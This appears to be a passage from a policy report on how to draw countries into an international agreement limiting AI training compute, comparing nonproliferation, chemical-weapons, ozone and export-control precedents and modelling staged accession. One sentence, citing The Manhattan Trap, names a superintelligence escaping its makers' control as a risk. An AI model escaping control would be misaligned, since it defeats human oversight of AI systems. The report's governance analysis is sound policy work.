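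The prospect of buying reactors helped persuade South Korea to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but stopping its weapons effort took a threat to its security. South Korea signed the treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in April 1975, when it wanted Canadian and American reactors and both suppliers were pressing it to join. It still tried to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for bombs, but dropped the purchase in early 1976 after Washington warned that the whole relationship, including American protection, was at risk.

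Several statistical studies also point to pressure and protection as inducements. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, 2014) finds that countries with a powerful protector are less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) describes the Nonproliferation Treaty as a joint effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which is close to what MIRI expects of the United States and China.

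Membership itself seems to matter too. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue weapons, even after accounting for the fact that countries with no interest in weapons are more likely to join.

The promised help sometimes worked against the treaty's purpose. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) finds that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) finds a similar link for IAEA assistance related to nuclear fuel. The agency also helps countries treat cancer and breed crops, which does not bring them closer to a bomb. A compute agreement would involve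 the same choice, between giving members chips and giving them useful results from computing.

Promises of protection can fail as well. When Ukraine joined the NPT in 1994, it received fuel for its reactors, American money for dismantling Soviet missiles, and assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. The fuel and money arrived, but Russia broke its assurance in 2014. Taiwan and South Korea would have this example in mind if a compute agreement offered them security promises instead of benefits they could use immediately.

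### Refusing to trade with outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. It took effect in April 1997 with 87 members. Its limits on trade with non-members are stricter for chemicals that are closer to being weapons. Members may not supply the most dangerous chemicals to non-members. In April 2000 they also stopped trading a second group with non-members, which includes an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Factories use a third group in very large quantities, for example to make plastics. Exporters may sell these to a non-member only if the buyer's government certifies that they will not go into weapons.

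The Chemical Weapons Convention's coming trade ban had its most visible effect in the United States. The main American chemical trade association estimated that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. That was about 1% of the industry's exports, but it gave companies a reason to lobby for a treaty that would send inspectors into their own plants. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Trade was one of several reasons to join. A country that stayed out would also have had no seat on the governing council.

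Membership was about 135 when the second ban began and 181 by the end of 2006. Many of the later members had almost no chemical industry, so trade probably explains little of that growth. The treaty's agency had started a campaign of visits and legal help in 2003. Egypt and Israel stayed out for reasons of regional security, which mattered more to them than chemical sales. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and later used chemical weapons again.

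The Montreal Protocol restricted more trade. It aimed to end the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans and used to clean electronics. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990. In 1993 they also stopped selling CFCs to non-members and importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the same limits as members.

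South Korea, which exported large amounts of electronics and appliances, joined the Montreal Protocol in February 1992. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) reports that fear of losing exports was an important reason. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) credits the treaty's limits on trade with non-members with much of its success. Barrett explains that other countries believed the threat of these limits because members had their own reason to stop the trade. The ozone layer would have gained little if CFC factories had moved to countries outside the treaty.

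A refusal to sell chips would be credible for the same reason, since members that fear dangerous AI would not want outsiders to have the chips anyway. A ban on importing AI services would be less credible because it would also hurt members' own firms. Some import bans would also be impossible to enforce. The Montreal negotiators considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but members decided in 1993 that this was impractical. The plan by Trager and colleagues to keep out products whose supply chains include uncertified AI would run into the same problem.

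The ozone treaty also had an advantage that a compute agreement would lack. By the early 1990s chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell, so a country could give up CFCs without giving up refrigeration. A country that stopped training large AI models would have no comparable substitute, although it could keep using existing models.

### Money and extra time

The threat of trade bans was not enough to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. The original text let developing countries delay their reductions by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Both governments still refused to join unless richer countries paid for the change.

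In June 1990 the members met in London and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They planned $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. This is good evidence that the fund changed their decisions, because both countries had said in advance what they wanted in return for joining. The trade bans due in 1993 probably helped too, so the case is better evidence for combining payments with penalties than for payments alone.

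The fund also gave developing countries equal control over its spending. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on its committee, and richer countries hold the rest. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority within each group. MIRI's Executive Council would give developing countries no such vote.

The fund paid large grants in instalments. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to end its CFC production by 2010, with yearly payments that depended on proof that output was falling. The fund could therefore stop paying a country that cheated, and the money did not help anyone make more CFCs. But instalments only deter cheating while some remain unpaid. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A fund for compute should continue some payments after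 a country has complied.

Even if adjusting for inflation doubled the original $240 million, the money would buy only 16,000 H100s at $30,000 each, less than 2% of the chips at a one-gigawatt site. A fund of that size could pay for chip registers and customs training in many poor countries, but it couldn't compensate the owner of a large data centre.

Giving some countries extra time to comply would work badly for AI. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after ten years a computer could match what would have taken 59,000 times as much compute at the start. Even during a two-year exemption from a training ceiling, the compute needed would fall ninefold. It would be safer to give poorer countries longer to register small clusters but apply the ceiling to everyone from the first day.

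### Easier licences for countries with matching controls

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) began work in 1950 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and later China. It had no treaty. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, and any of them could veto an exception. By the time it closed in 1994, COCOM had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

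Soviet buyers could evade the controls by buying American technology through neutral countries, much as smugglers now move AI chips through third countries. The United States used both penalties and rewards to stop this. In 1984, for example, the Swedish company Datasaab had to pay about $3 million over technology it had sold to the Soviet Union. From 1985, under section 5(k) of its export law, the United States offered a non-member the same licence treatment as a COCOM member if the non-member's controls were comparable in practice. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland tightened their rules during the 1980s and got easier access to American technology. Singapore and South Korea received some of the benefits.

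A neutral government could accept this offer more easily than membership because it could pass its own laws instead of joining a Western bloc. India or Malaysia might prefer a similar arrangement to signing a treaty written in Washington and Beijing. But it is hard to tell how much the rewards alone achieved, since the same governments knew that refusing could cut their companies off from American parts.

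Licences are easy to withdraw because a government can refuse the next one. But they spread the technology that the controls are meant to protect, so the supplier has to trust the buyer's checks on resale. COCOM had no inspectors to verify such checks, even among its members. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it make quieter submarine propellers, and the sale became public only in 1987. Congress then barred the company's products from the United States for three years.

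Michael Mastanduno argues in *Economic Containment* (1992) that allies cooperated best when the United States followed the rules strictly, and less well when it kept asking for exceptions. Suppliers of AI chips would need to keep their controls stable at home if they want other countries to copy them.

### The tiers of the Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued rules that would have offered easier access to AI chips in return for stricter controls. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rules divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen countries, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could import chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could import none. Each of the remaining countries, from India to Yemen, could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027,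 not counting orders of up to 1,699.

A company from the middle tier could install more chips if it met strict security standards and cut its supply ties with China. Its limit would have risen from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027. The US government "strongly encouraged" such companies to obtain an assurance from their own government first. The White House also offered to double a country's basic cap if its government signed an agreement that brought its export controls and technology security closer to American policy.

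American cloud companies could also build in these countries, but each had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The US government could therefore let a country use more AI without giving that country's own companies control of the chips.

The offer had a limit that COCOM's did not. CSIS points out that the rule aimed to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the leading AI systems, however well its companies behaved. The rule also placed Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, in that tier. Malaysia stood to lose most, because analysts expected its data centres to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, since they had previously needed a licence for every advanced chip. Whether a country sees a quota as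 a reward or a punishment can therefore depend on what it could buy before.

CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might build less advanced AI technology together to avoid depending on the United States, or turn to open models, many of them Chinese. That prediction was never properly tested, because in May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The reactions show that governments resent a public ranking, but four months was too short to show whether they would have changed their laws to get a higher ranking.

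### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration negotiated separately with each buyer. In May 2025 it announced large deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the Emirates would be able to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the country at most a tenth of that number over almost three years. A government that remembers this will probably hold out for its own deal before it accepts common terms.

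In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those at home and to bring their national security rules closer to American ones. In July 2025, Egan described the detailed security measures as still under development.

*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) recommends terms for Washington to demand. A company receiving many chips would have to cut ownership ties with China, remove Chinese network equipment and report regularly where the chips are. It would also have to stop Chinese customers from using the chips remotely to train advanced models, and get permission before passing them on. The host government would back these promises with legal guarantees. Most of these terms would also suit a compute agreement, but they protect American technology from China and do not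 limit the AI that the United States or the Emirates build.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 of these chips are equivalent to about 130,000 H100s.

To keep its access to American technology, G42 had already begun to replace Huawei equipment under pressure from the United States, and by February 2024 it had sold its shares in Chinese companies. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. This is better evidence than the 2025 announcements, because G42 gave something up before it received its reward. But this was a commercial choice by one state-backed company, and the Emirates did not have to accept limits on their own AI.

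Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. But a cut-off would take effect slowly. If a country received 500,000 chips a year and each lasted four years, it would eventually have two million working chips. It would still have 1.5 million one year after a cut-off and a million after two. That would leave plenty of time for a breakout, a rush to build a forbidden system before others could stop it.

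The two analysts also suggest demands that have little to do with AI, such as an end to joint military exercises with China or support for American positions at the United Nations. The more of these demands a supplier adds, the less a buyer will trust that accepting AI safeguards is enough to get chips.

### What Washington asks for now

The latest American rule relies more on penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

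The limits on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies apply above 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their exports to the United States, require more licences or lower their status under American export rules. Its summary of the rule mentions no reward for governments that improve their own controls.

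Governments are now negotiating the details individually. By 18 November Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia has accepted the rule for American firms but rejects limits on investors from other countries. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's position suggests that a host will tolerate conditions on American chips in American-owned sites more readily than conditions on whom else it does business with, and MIRI's draft would impose both.

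American policy towards China has also both tightened and loosened this year. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, although China had accepted no agreement on AI safety. Other governments will concede less in return for access if China, the main target of the controls, can get chips without joining an agreement. They will also want a promise that lasts longer than one administration, since the terms for the middle tier have changed several times in less than two years.

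### Sharing the benefits of AI

Members of an agreement could share more than chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups what they could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The paper presents a promise to share as one way to keep countries from ignoring common safety standards or racing to build their own systems.

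Computing power is the most flexible of the resources. Members could run a shared pool, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN, or pay for developers in poorer countries to rent time from cloud companies. The provider can increase or stop access at any time and can check whether customers are training risky models, whereas chips are much harder to get back once handed over. Dennis and colleagues caution that computing power alone may be of little use to a country without engineers, data and a reliable internet connection, which about a third of the world's population lacks.

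Access to finished models would help more people and require fewer specialists. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, where a year's subscription at $20 a month costs at least a fifth of the average yearly income. If users reach the model online, the company can watch for misuse and cut off a country that breaks the rules, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Online access still lets developers copy some of the model's capability by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation.

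Giving countries money spreads less AI capability than other inducements and lets each country choose what it needs. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, or set up a global fund that holds shares in the companies and pays out the dividends. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues doubt that donors would keep such promises without binding rules. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

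The table shows, for each option, whether members could take the benefit away from a cheater and whether the benefit would spread the ability that the agreement is meant to limit.

| Benefit | Can members withdraw it? | Does it spread the restricted capability? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips delivered to the country | Slowly, by refusing new chips and repairs | Yes |
| Computing time in a monitored data centre | Yes, almost at once | Little, if the operator checks the work |
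| Online access to advanced models | Yes, almost at once | Some, through distillation |
| Models that anyone can download | No | Yes |
| Money paid in instalments | Future payments only | Not directly, though it could pay for chips or staff |

Computing time and online access do best on these tests, but they also leave the recipient most exposed, because a supplier that can cut off a cheater within hours can also cut off a country that has broken no rule. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services and then face new demands. A powerful state could also restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction as a benefit. If Washington now asked Singapore for unrelated concessions in return for relief from the November licences, Singapore could reasonably see the relief as this kind of offer.

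An agreement could reduce this danger by having a committee decide whether to withdraw benefits, with neither donors nor recipients able to decide alone, as in the Multilateral Fund's committee. It could also require published evidence of a breach and a short notice period, except when a breakout seems likely. These rules would slow punishment, but more countries would believe they could keep the benefits they had joined for.

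### Which inducements suit which countries

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would want compensation and guaranteed sales more than chips or lithography machines. China received $150 million for ending CFC production, which is a precedent for paying producers, but compensating chip companies would cost many times as much.

Countries that host data centres want a steady supply of chips and customers. G42's behaviour suggests that phased licences suit them, provided inspectors can count the chips that have already arrived. India and the Emirates could also ask for access to the best AI models the agreement permits, on the same terms as the founders.

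Poorer states with few chips have little to give up, so modest help could persuade them to join. A fund with a fixed budget would be more convincing than MIRI's general offers of help.

| Kind of country | Inducements that fit | Closest precedent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea | Guaranteed share of permitted production; compensation for lost sales; lasting access to American parts and licences | Multilateral Fund payments to CFC producers; COCOM licence benefits | Compensation could cost billions of dollars a year, and a later government could withdraw the licences |
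| Data-centre hosts, such as the Emirates, India and Malaysia | Chip licences in stages; equal access to permitted models; customers for running finished models | The Gulf chip deals | Chips already delivered keep working for years after a breach |
| Poorer states with few chips | Money in instalments; computing time in monitored data centres; cheaper online access; longer deadlines for registering small clusters | The Multilateral Fund and the Montreal grace period | Donors may not pay, and recipients may become dependent on suppliers that can cut them off |

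## Whether admitting members in stages strengthens the agreement

Negotiators could hardly settle licences, compensation and council seats with dozens of governments at once, so a compute agreement would probably grow in stages. In staged accession, countries can join in successive groups, as in the six stages Scher and colleagues outline, or each new member can take on its duties step by step. Supporters argue that a few committed founders can write strict rules and then admit others on those terms. Critics reply that a country left outside keeps buying chips, hires more researchers and demands more in return for joining. Whether the stricter rules outweigh the harm from delay depends mostly on how many chips the latecomers own.

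### Why a small founding group could be stricter

Many international organisations start with few members and expand over time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that this can be a rational choice for founders. If they begin with the governments that most want to cooperate, they can set a demanding standard and admit other governments as they become willing to accept it.

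Michael Gilligan, a political scientist who disputes their conclusion, gives a simple version of their model in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Eleven countries pollute the same body of water and must all obey one limit. They are numbered from the country that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven vote, country six's preferred limit will win a majority against any other. If the first five form their own group, country three's much stricter limit will win. The European Community began with six members partly because other European governments did not want to integrate as far.

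Research on trade agreements offers some support for the idea that admitting members in stages strengthens an agreement. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups find deep cooperation harder when they negotiate their first agreement, because their members want different things. They expect the problem to disappear in follow-up agreements.

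In the voting model, new members weaken the rules by voting for weaker ones. They could not do this under MIRI's draft treaty, because ordinary members have no vote on the training ceiling. India could join on the first day without weakening the rules, unless the founders had already offered it a higher ceiling to get it to sign. The argument for a small group therefore applies more to writing the treaty than to admitting members.

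### Why more members need not mean weaker rules

Gilligan shows that the conflict between breadth and strictness disappears if members can accept different limits. In this model, one country proposes a limit for each of the others, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited country accepts. If a member later cheats, the others return to their old pollution levels for a while. In one example, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

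| | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three low polluters | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| High polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The high polluter makes a smaller percentage cut than any other member, but its membership lets the proposer ask more of the other three. They benefit from the high polluter's cut, so they will accept stricter limits than they would in a treaty of four without it. The founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 trade treaty, also admitted some of the most protectionist countries in the world, and no core member tried to keep such countries out to protect the depth of the agreement.

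Many duties in a compute agreement could vary in this way. India could have longer to register small clusters, and South Korea could have a guaranteed share of chip production, without changing other members' duties. The training ceiling is different because a superintelligence built under one country's lenient ceiling would endanger everyone, whereas even a small pollution cut by a reluctant country reduces the total. Gilligan's result therefore supports flexible terms for most duties, but not for the ceiling or the chip monitoring needed to enforce it.

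The result also assumes that a refusal leaves everyone without a treaty for that round, which Gilligan acknowledges as a limitation. The high polluter in the example would be better off outside a treaty that the others kept, where it could enjoy their cuts and make none itself. It accepts only because there would be no treaty if it refused. Staged accession would break this assumption, because if the founders of a compute agreement announced that they would go ahead without a reluctant country, that country could refuse and still benefit from their restraint. It would need some other reason to join.

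### When joining becomes worthwhile

No authority can force a state to join a treaty or stop it from withdrawing, so the economist Scott Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looks for self-enforcing treaties, whose own terms punish free-riding. His best-known result is that, without outside penalties, such treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation would achieve little.

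*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that in environmental models, members can reward a new member by cutting pollution further and punish a departure by cutting less. The treaty is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Under a halt on superintelligence, even a mild version of this punishment would require members to resume dangerous training, so they would have to rely on trade restrictions instead.

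A toy model with invented numbers shows how trade restrictions could make an agreement grow. Joining costs a country 10 and brings a direct benefit of 1. Every existing member also imposes a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider, which a country escapes by joining. With *n* existing members, a country joins when

1 + 0.5*n* ≥ 10,

or once there are 18 members. At 17 the agreement stalls, and at 18 all the remaining countries join one after another. The ozone treaty grew somewhat like this: according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market for refrigerants outside it shrank until staying out made little sense.

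A group that is too small will also fall apart. If ten ordinary countries joined, any of them could leave and save the cost of 10, while losing only the direct benefit of 1 and 4.5 in penalties from the other nine. A group of 19 would stay together, because a country that left would face penalties from the 18 others.

A subsidy persuades a country to join when there are fewer members. Each unit of subsidy replaces the penalties of two members, so a country offered 4 units would join once there are 10 members instead of 18. Suppose five founders will stay whatever happens. They must pay the sixth country 6.5, the seventh 6, and so on down to 0.5 for the eighteenth, or 45.5 in total. The nineteenth joins without a subsidy, and the founders can then stop paying because no member would gain by leaving.

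If all thirteen countries insisted on the same 6.5, the bill would rise to 84.5. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes the general trade-off. Equal terms waste incentives on countries that would have joined for less, but separate deals take more negotiation. In this example, separate deals save 3 per country, so they are worthwhile if each costs less than that to negotiate.

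Founders with a larger direct benefit can start the process without subsidies. A government that fears superintelligence enough to value an agreement at 10 will join even if no other country has. With six such governments as members, a seventh would join if it valued membership at 7, an eighth at 6.5, and so on. But if no remaining country valued membership at more than 4, the group would stay at six unless the founders paid the next country 3 to make up the difference. Founders should therefore spend their money on closing such gaps rather than divide it evenly among countries.

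Some members' penalties would also be larger than others'. If American and Chinese penalties together were worth 9, every other country would join once those two had agreed, which is roughly what MIRI expects. If only one superpower belonged and its penalty was worth 5, eight ordinary members would also have to join before the rest did.

The toy model's result matches a finding about timing in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*. In the paper's model, the best policy is to use only rewards while few countries cooperate and to switch to punishment once cooperation reaches a set level. A compute agreement that began with heavy sanctions would be using them when they were least effective.

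The toy model so far leaves out what outsiders gain from the members' restraint. An outsider might attract customers and researchers that members had turned away. If each member's restraint were worth 0.3 to an outsider, the net penalty per member would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the agreement would need 45 members before others joined unaided. If it were worth 0.5 or more, outsiders would never join unaided, so staged accession works only if each new member adds more to the penalty for staying out than to the reward.

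Those rewards depend partly on how dangerous a government believes superintelligence to be. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build it is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would prefer mutual restraint but races because it expects others to. They reason that a technology powerful enough to defeat every rival could provoke a pre-emptive attack, escape its makers' control, or give whoever runs it too much power at home. A government that accepts this has little to gain from racing while others hold back. But the argument depends on governments understanding the danger, and it does not cover countries that only want to sell AI services or rent out chips.

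### Waiting until enough countries have signed

A minimum-participation clause lets governments sign early without taking on the treaty's obligations alone. If the clause in the toy model required 19 members, the first country to sign would have no obligations until 18 others had signed. The 20% rule in the middle-power treaty is one such clause. *Earth stewardship* explains why these conditions help: if each nation prefers to do its part as long as most others commit to theirs, nations are less tempted to defect and the task becomes one of coordination.

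A clause can also block a treaty if it names the countries that must join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires 44 listed states to ratify it. The United States, China and several others have not, so it is still not in force. The ozone treaty instead took effect once it had at least eleven members that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the restricted chemicals. A compute agreement could also set a threshold based on chips, but a share of the world's chips would be the wrong measure.

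### How many chips can stay outside

At the rate used earlier for MIRI's limits, 10^15 useful operations a second per H100, the time that a stock of *N* chips needs for a training run of *C* operations is

*C* / (*N* × 10^15) seconds.

| H100-equivalents outside the agreement | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
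| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |

This formula does not depend on how many chips the members have. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share of the total. Epoch AI's estimates for China imply that the world has very roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If an agreement covered 99% of them, the other 200,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in six days. At 99.9% coverage, the remaining 20,000 would need 58 days. If the world's stock then grew to 50 million with coverage still at 99.9%, 50,000 would be outside the agreement and would need only 23 days.

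The calculation assumes that one project can use all the outside chips together. If 200,000 chips were spread evenly over 100 countries that did not cooperate, each country would have 2,000 and would need about 19 months. Slow links between data centres would lengthen that time. The most useful measure is therefore the largest number of chips that one non-party, or several working together, could devote to a single run.

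Better training methods shorten these times. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, a country with 1,000 chips could match today's 10^26 run in about 130 days two years from now. A chip stock small enough to ignore this year may therefore matter in two years.

### Which countries should join first

In MIRI's timetable for registering clusters, Scher and colleagues set each deadline shortly before a cluster of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, for example, would need 12 days, and its deadline is day 10. The same logic suggests that a country should join, or at least accept monitoring, before its chips could complete a run that members consider dangerous.

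At 10^24 FLOP, this would require nearly every country with a large data centre to join before the first day. But MIRI chose that ceiling to leave a safety margin. A limit of 10^26 FLOP, where Belfield's plan would start to require notification, gives governments more time but carries more risk. The table uses that limit and accounts for better methods.

| Kind of country | When it should join | Reason |
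|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Before the ceiling takes effect | They have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute |
| States whose firms make AI processors, high-bandwidth memory or EUV machines | Before the ceiling takes effect | Without them, the number of chips outside could keep growing |
| Other countries with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents | Before the ceiling takes effect | They could reach 10^26 FLOP in under four months |
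| Countries with 1,000 to 10,000 | Within about four months | The largest of them would need 117 days |
| Countries with fewer than 1,000 | Within about two years | A country with nearly 1,000 could wait a year for better methods and finish a comparable run in the next |

The Emirates would be among the early members because the chips that the US Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 would alone put the country above 100,000 H100-equivalents once they arrive. The Netherlands would also join early, even if it had few AI chips, because ASML is based there. Countries that chips pass through on the way to buyers, such as Malaysia and Singapore, would need to begin customs checks before the ceiling took effect, regardless of how many chips they kept.

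The 20% rule would produce a different order. Nigeria and the Philippines would help meet that rule's population requirement but could join a compute agreement late. A small, rich country with one very large data centre would barely affect either total but would have to join at the start.

The founders could write the same idea into the minimum-participation clause, so that the agreement would take effect only when no non-party had more than 10,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents. To keep any host country from blocking the agreement by refusing to join, they could accept interim monitoring in place of membership. A government that was still negotiating its council seat would let inspectors count its chips and check how owners used them. If a country refused interim monitoring too, the founders would have to choose between delaying the agreement and starting it with that country's chips unmonitored.

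### What a country can do while it waits

Admitting members in stages is useful only if governments declare their chips honestly, and a country that knows it will join later has time to hide some. Suppose a country that hosts data centres receives 500,000 chips a year, about the number discussed for the Emirates, and plans to join in two years. If officials diverted 2% of the deliveries over that time, they would have 20,000 hidden chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. The country could then join, declare the other 980,000 chips and appear to comply.

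Grace periods after joining create the same risk. The draft treaty gives members 120 days to register and consolidate their clusters, and 10,000 H100s take 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A government could complete a forbidden run of that size before its first register was due. This is a good reason to monitor the biggest clusters from the first day, as MIRI's appendix proposes. Scher and colleagues also suggest a slower schedule, in which members declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30 days. They warn that any staged schedule gives states more opportunities to set up secret sites.

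Supporters of staging point out that governments have often started by limiting what they could check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But the United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and kept testing for decades. A compute agreement that left small clusters for later could similarly encourage owners to split large clusters into small ones. The draft agreement forbids this, but inspectors could enforce that rule only if they knew where the chips had been before the split.

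Suppliers' records could provide that starting point. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. The founders could require each applicant to account for every chip sold into its territory since a fixed date before the agreement. A host that received a million chips would have to explain any missing chips, no matter when it joined. But this accounting would not reveal smuggled chips.

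People can also move before the last countries join, and a few emigrant researchers could greatly help a project outside the agreement. MIRI's draft would forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Members would also fund former AI developers' move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outside project to hire. These measures would deter researchers who hoped to return home, but would have little effect on those who had settled abroad for good. A long gap between the first and last countries joining would give more people time to leave.

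### What latecomers to the nuclear treaty gained

Latecomers may also get better terms. Three cases from the NPT are relevant, although none involved a race as fast as the one in AI.

China joined in March 1992 and France in August, more than two decades after the treaty took effect. Because both had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, they entered as recognised nuclear powers, with the same status as the three that had joined at the start. They lost very little by waiting. Until it joined, China was not bound by the treaty's export rules. According to American officials, China helped Pakistan's weapons programme, and in 1983 it secretly agreed to build a reactor in Algeria, which was also outside the treaty.

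China and France strengthened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when they joined in 1992, 22 years after it took effect, though other changes after the Cold War also helped. Their entry meant that all five recognised nuclear powers belonged to the treaty when its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The NPT could work without them for so long because its main purpose was to stop further countries from getting the bomb, and China and France already had it. A compute agreement could not work for 22 years without a country that had a million AI chips. The 1992 accessions are good evidence that late members can strengthen an agreement, but they give little reason to think founders can safely leave out an important country.

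The Additional Protocol shows that a treaty with many members can become stricter. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it declared. In 1997 the IAEA approved a protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. About 140 states now have one in force. Because states could accept it at different times, reluctant members did not hold back the rest, as Gilligan's argument would suggest.

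But reluctant members could refuse the stricter rules. Brazil and Argentina, which both have uranium enrichment plants, have not adopted the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. As a result, the stricter rules don't apply in some of the countries where inspectors would learn the most from them. Under MIRI's draft, amendments bind every member as soon as the United States and China agree, which would avoid this problem but give the other members no choice. If the founders want to give members that choice, they should settle the rules for finding undeclared chips before anyone joins.

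India's exemption is the most worrying precedent. India never joined the NPT, and tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. In September 2008, after the United States urged it to do so, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell India reactors and fuel anyway. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection, but kept its weapons and reserved the other eight reactors for its own purposes. It got the main commercial benefit of NPT membership without accepting the main duty. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it, but China sold it more reactors despite the group's rules.

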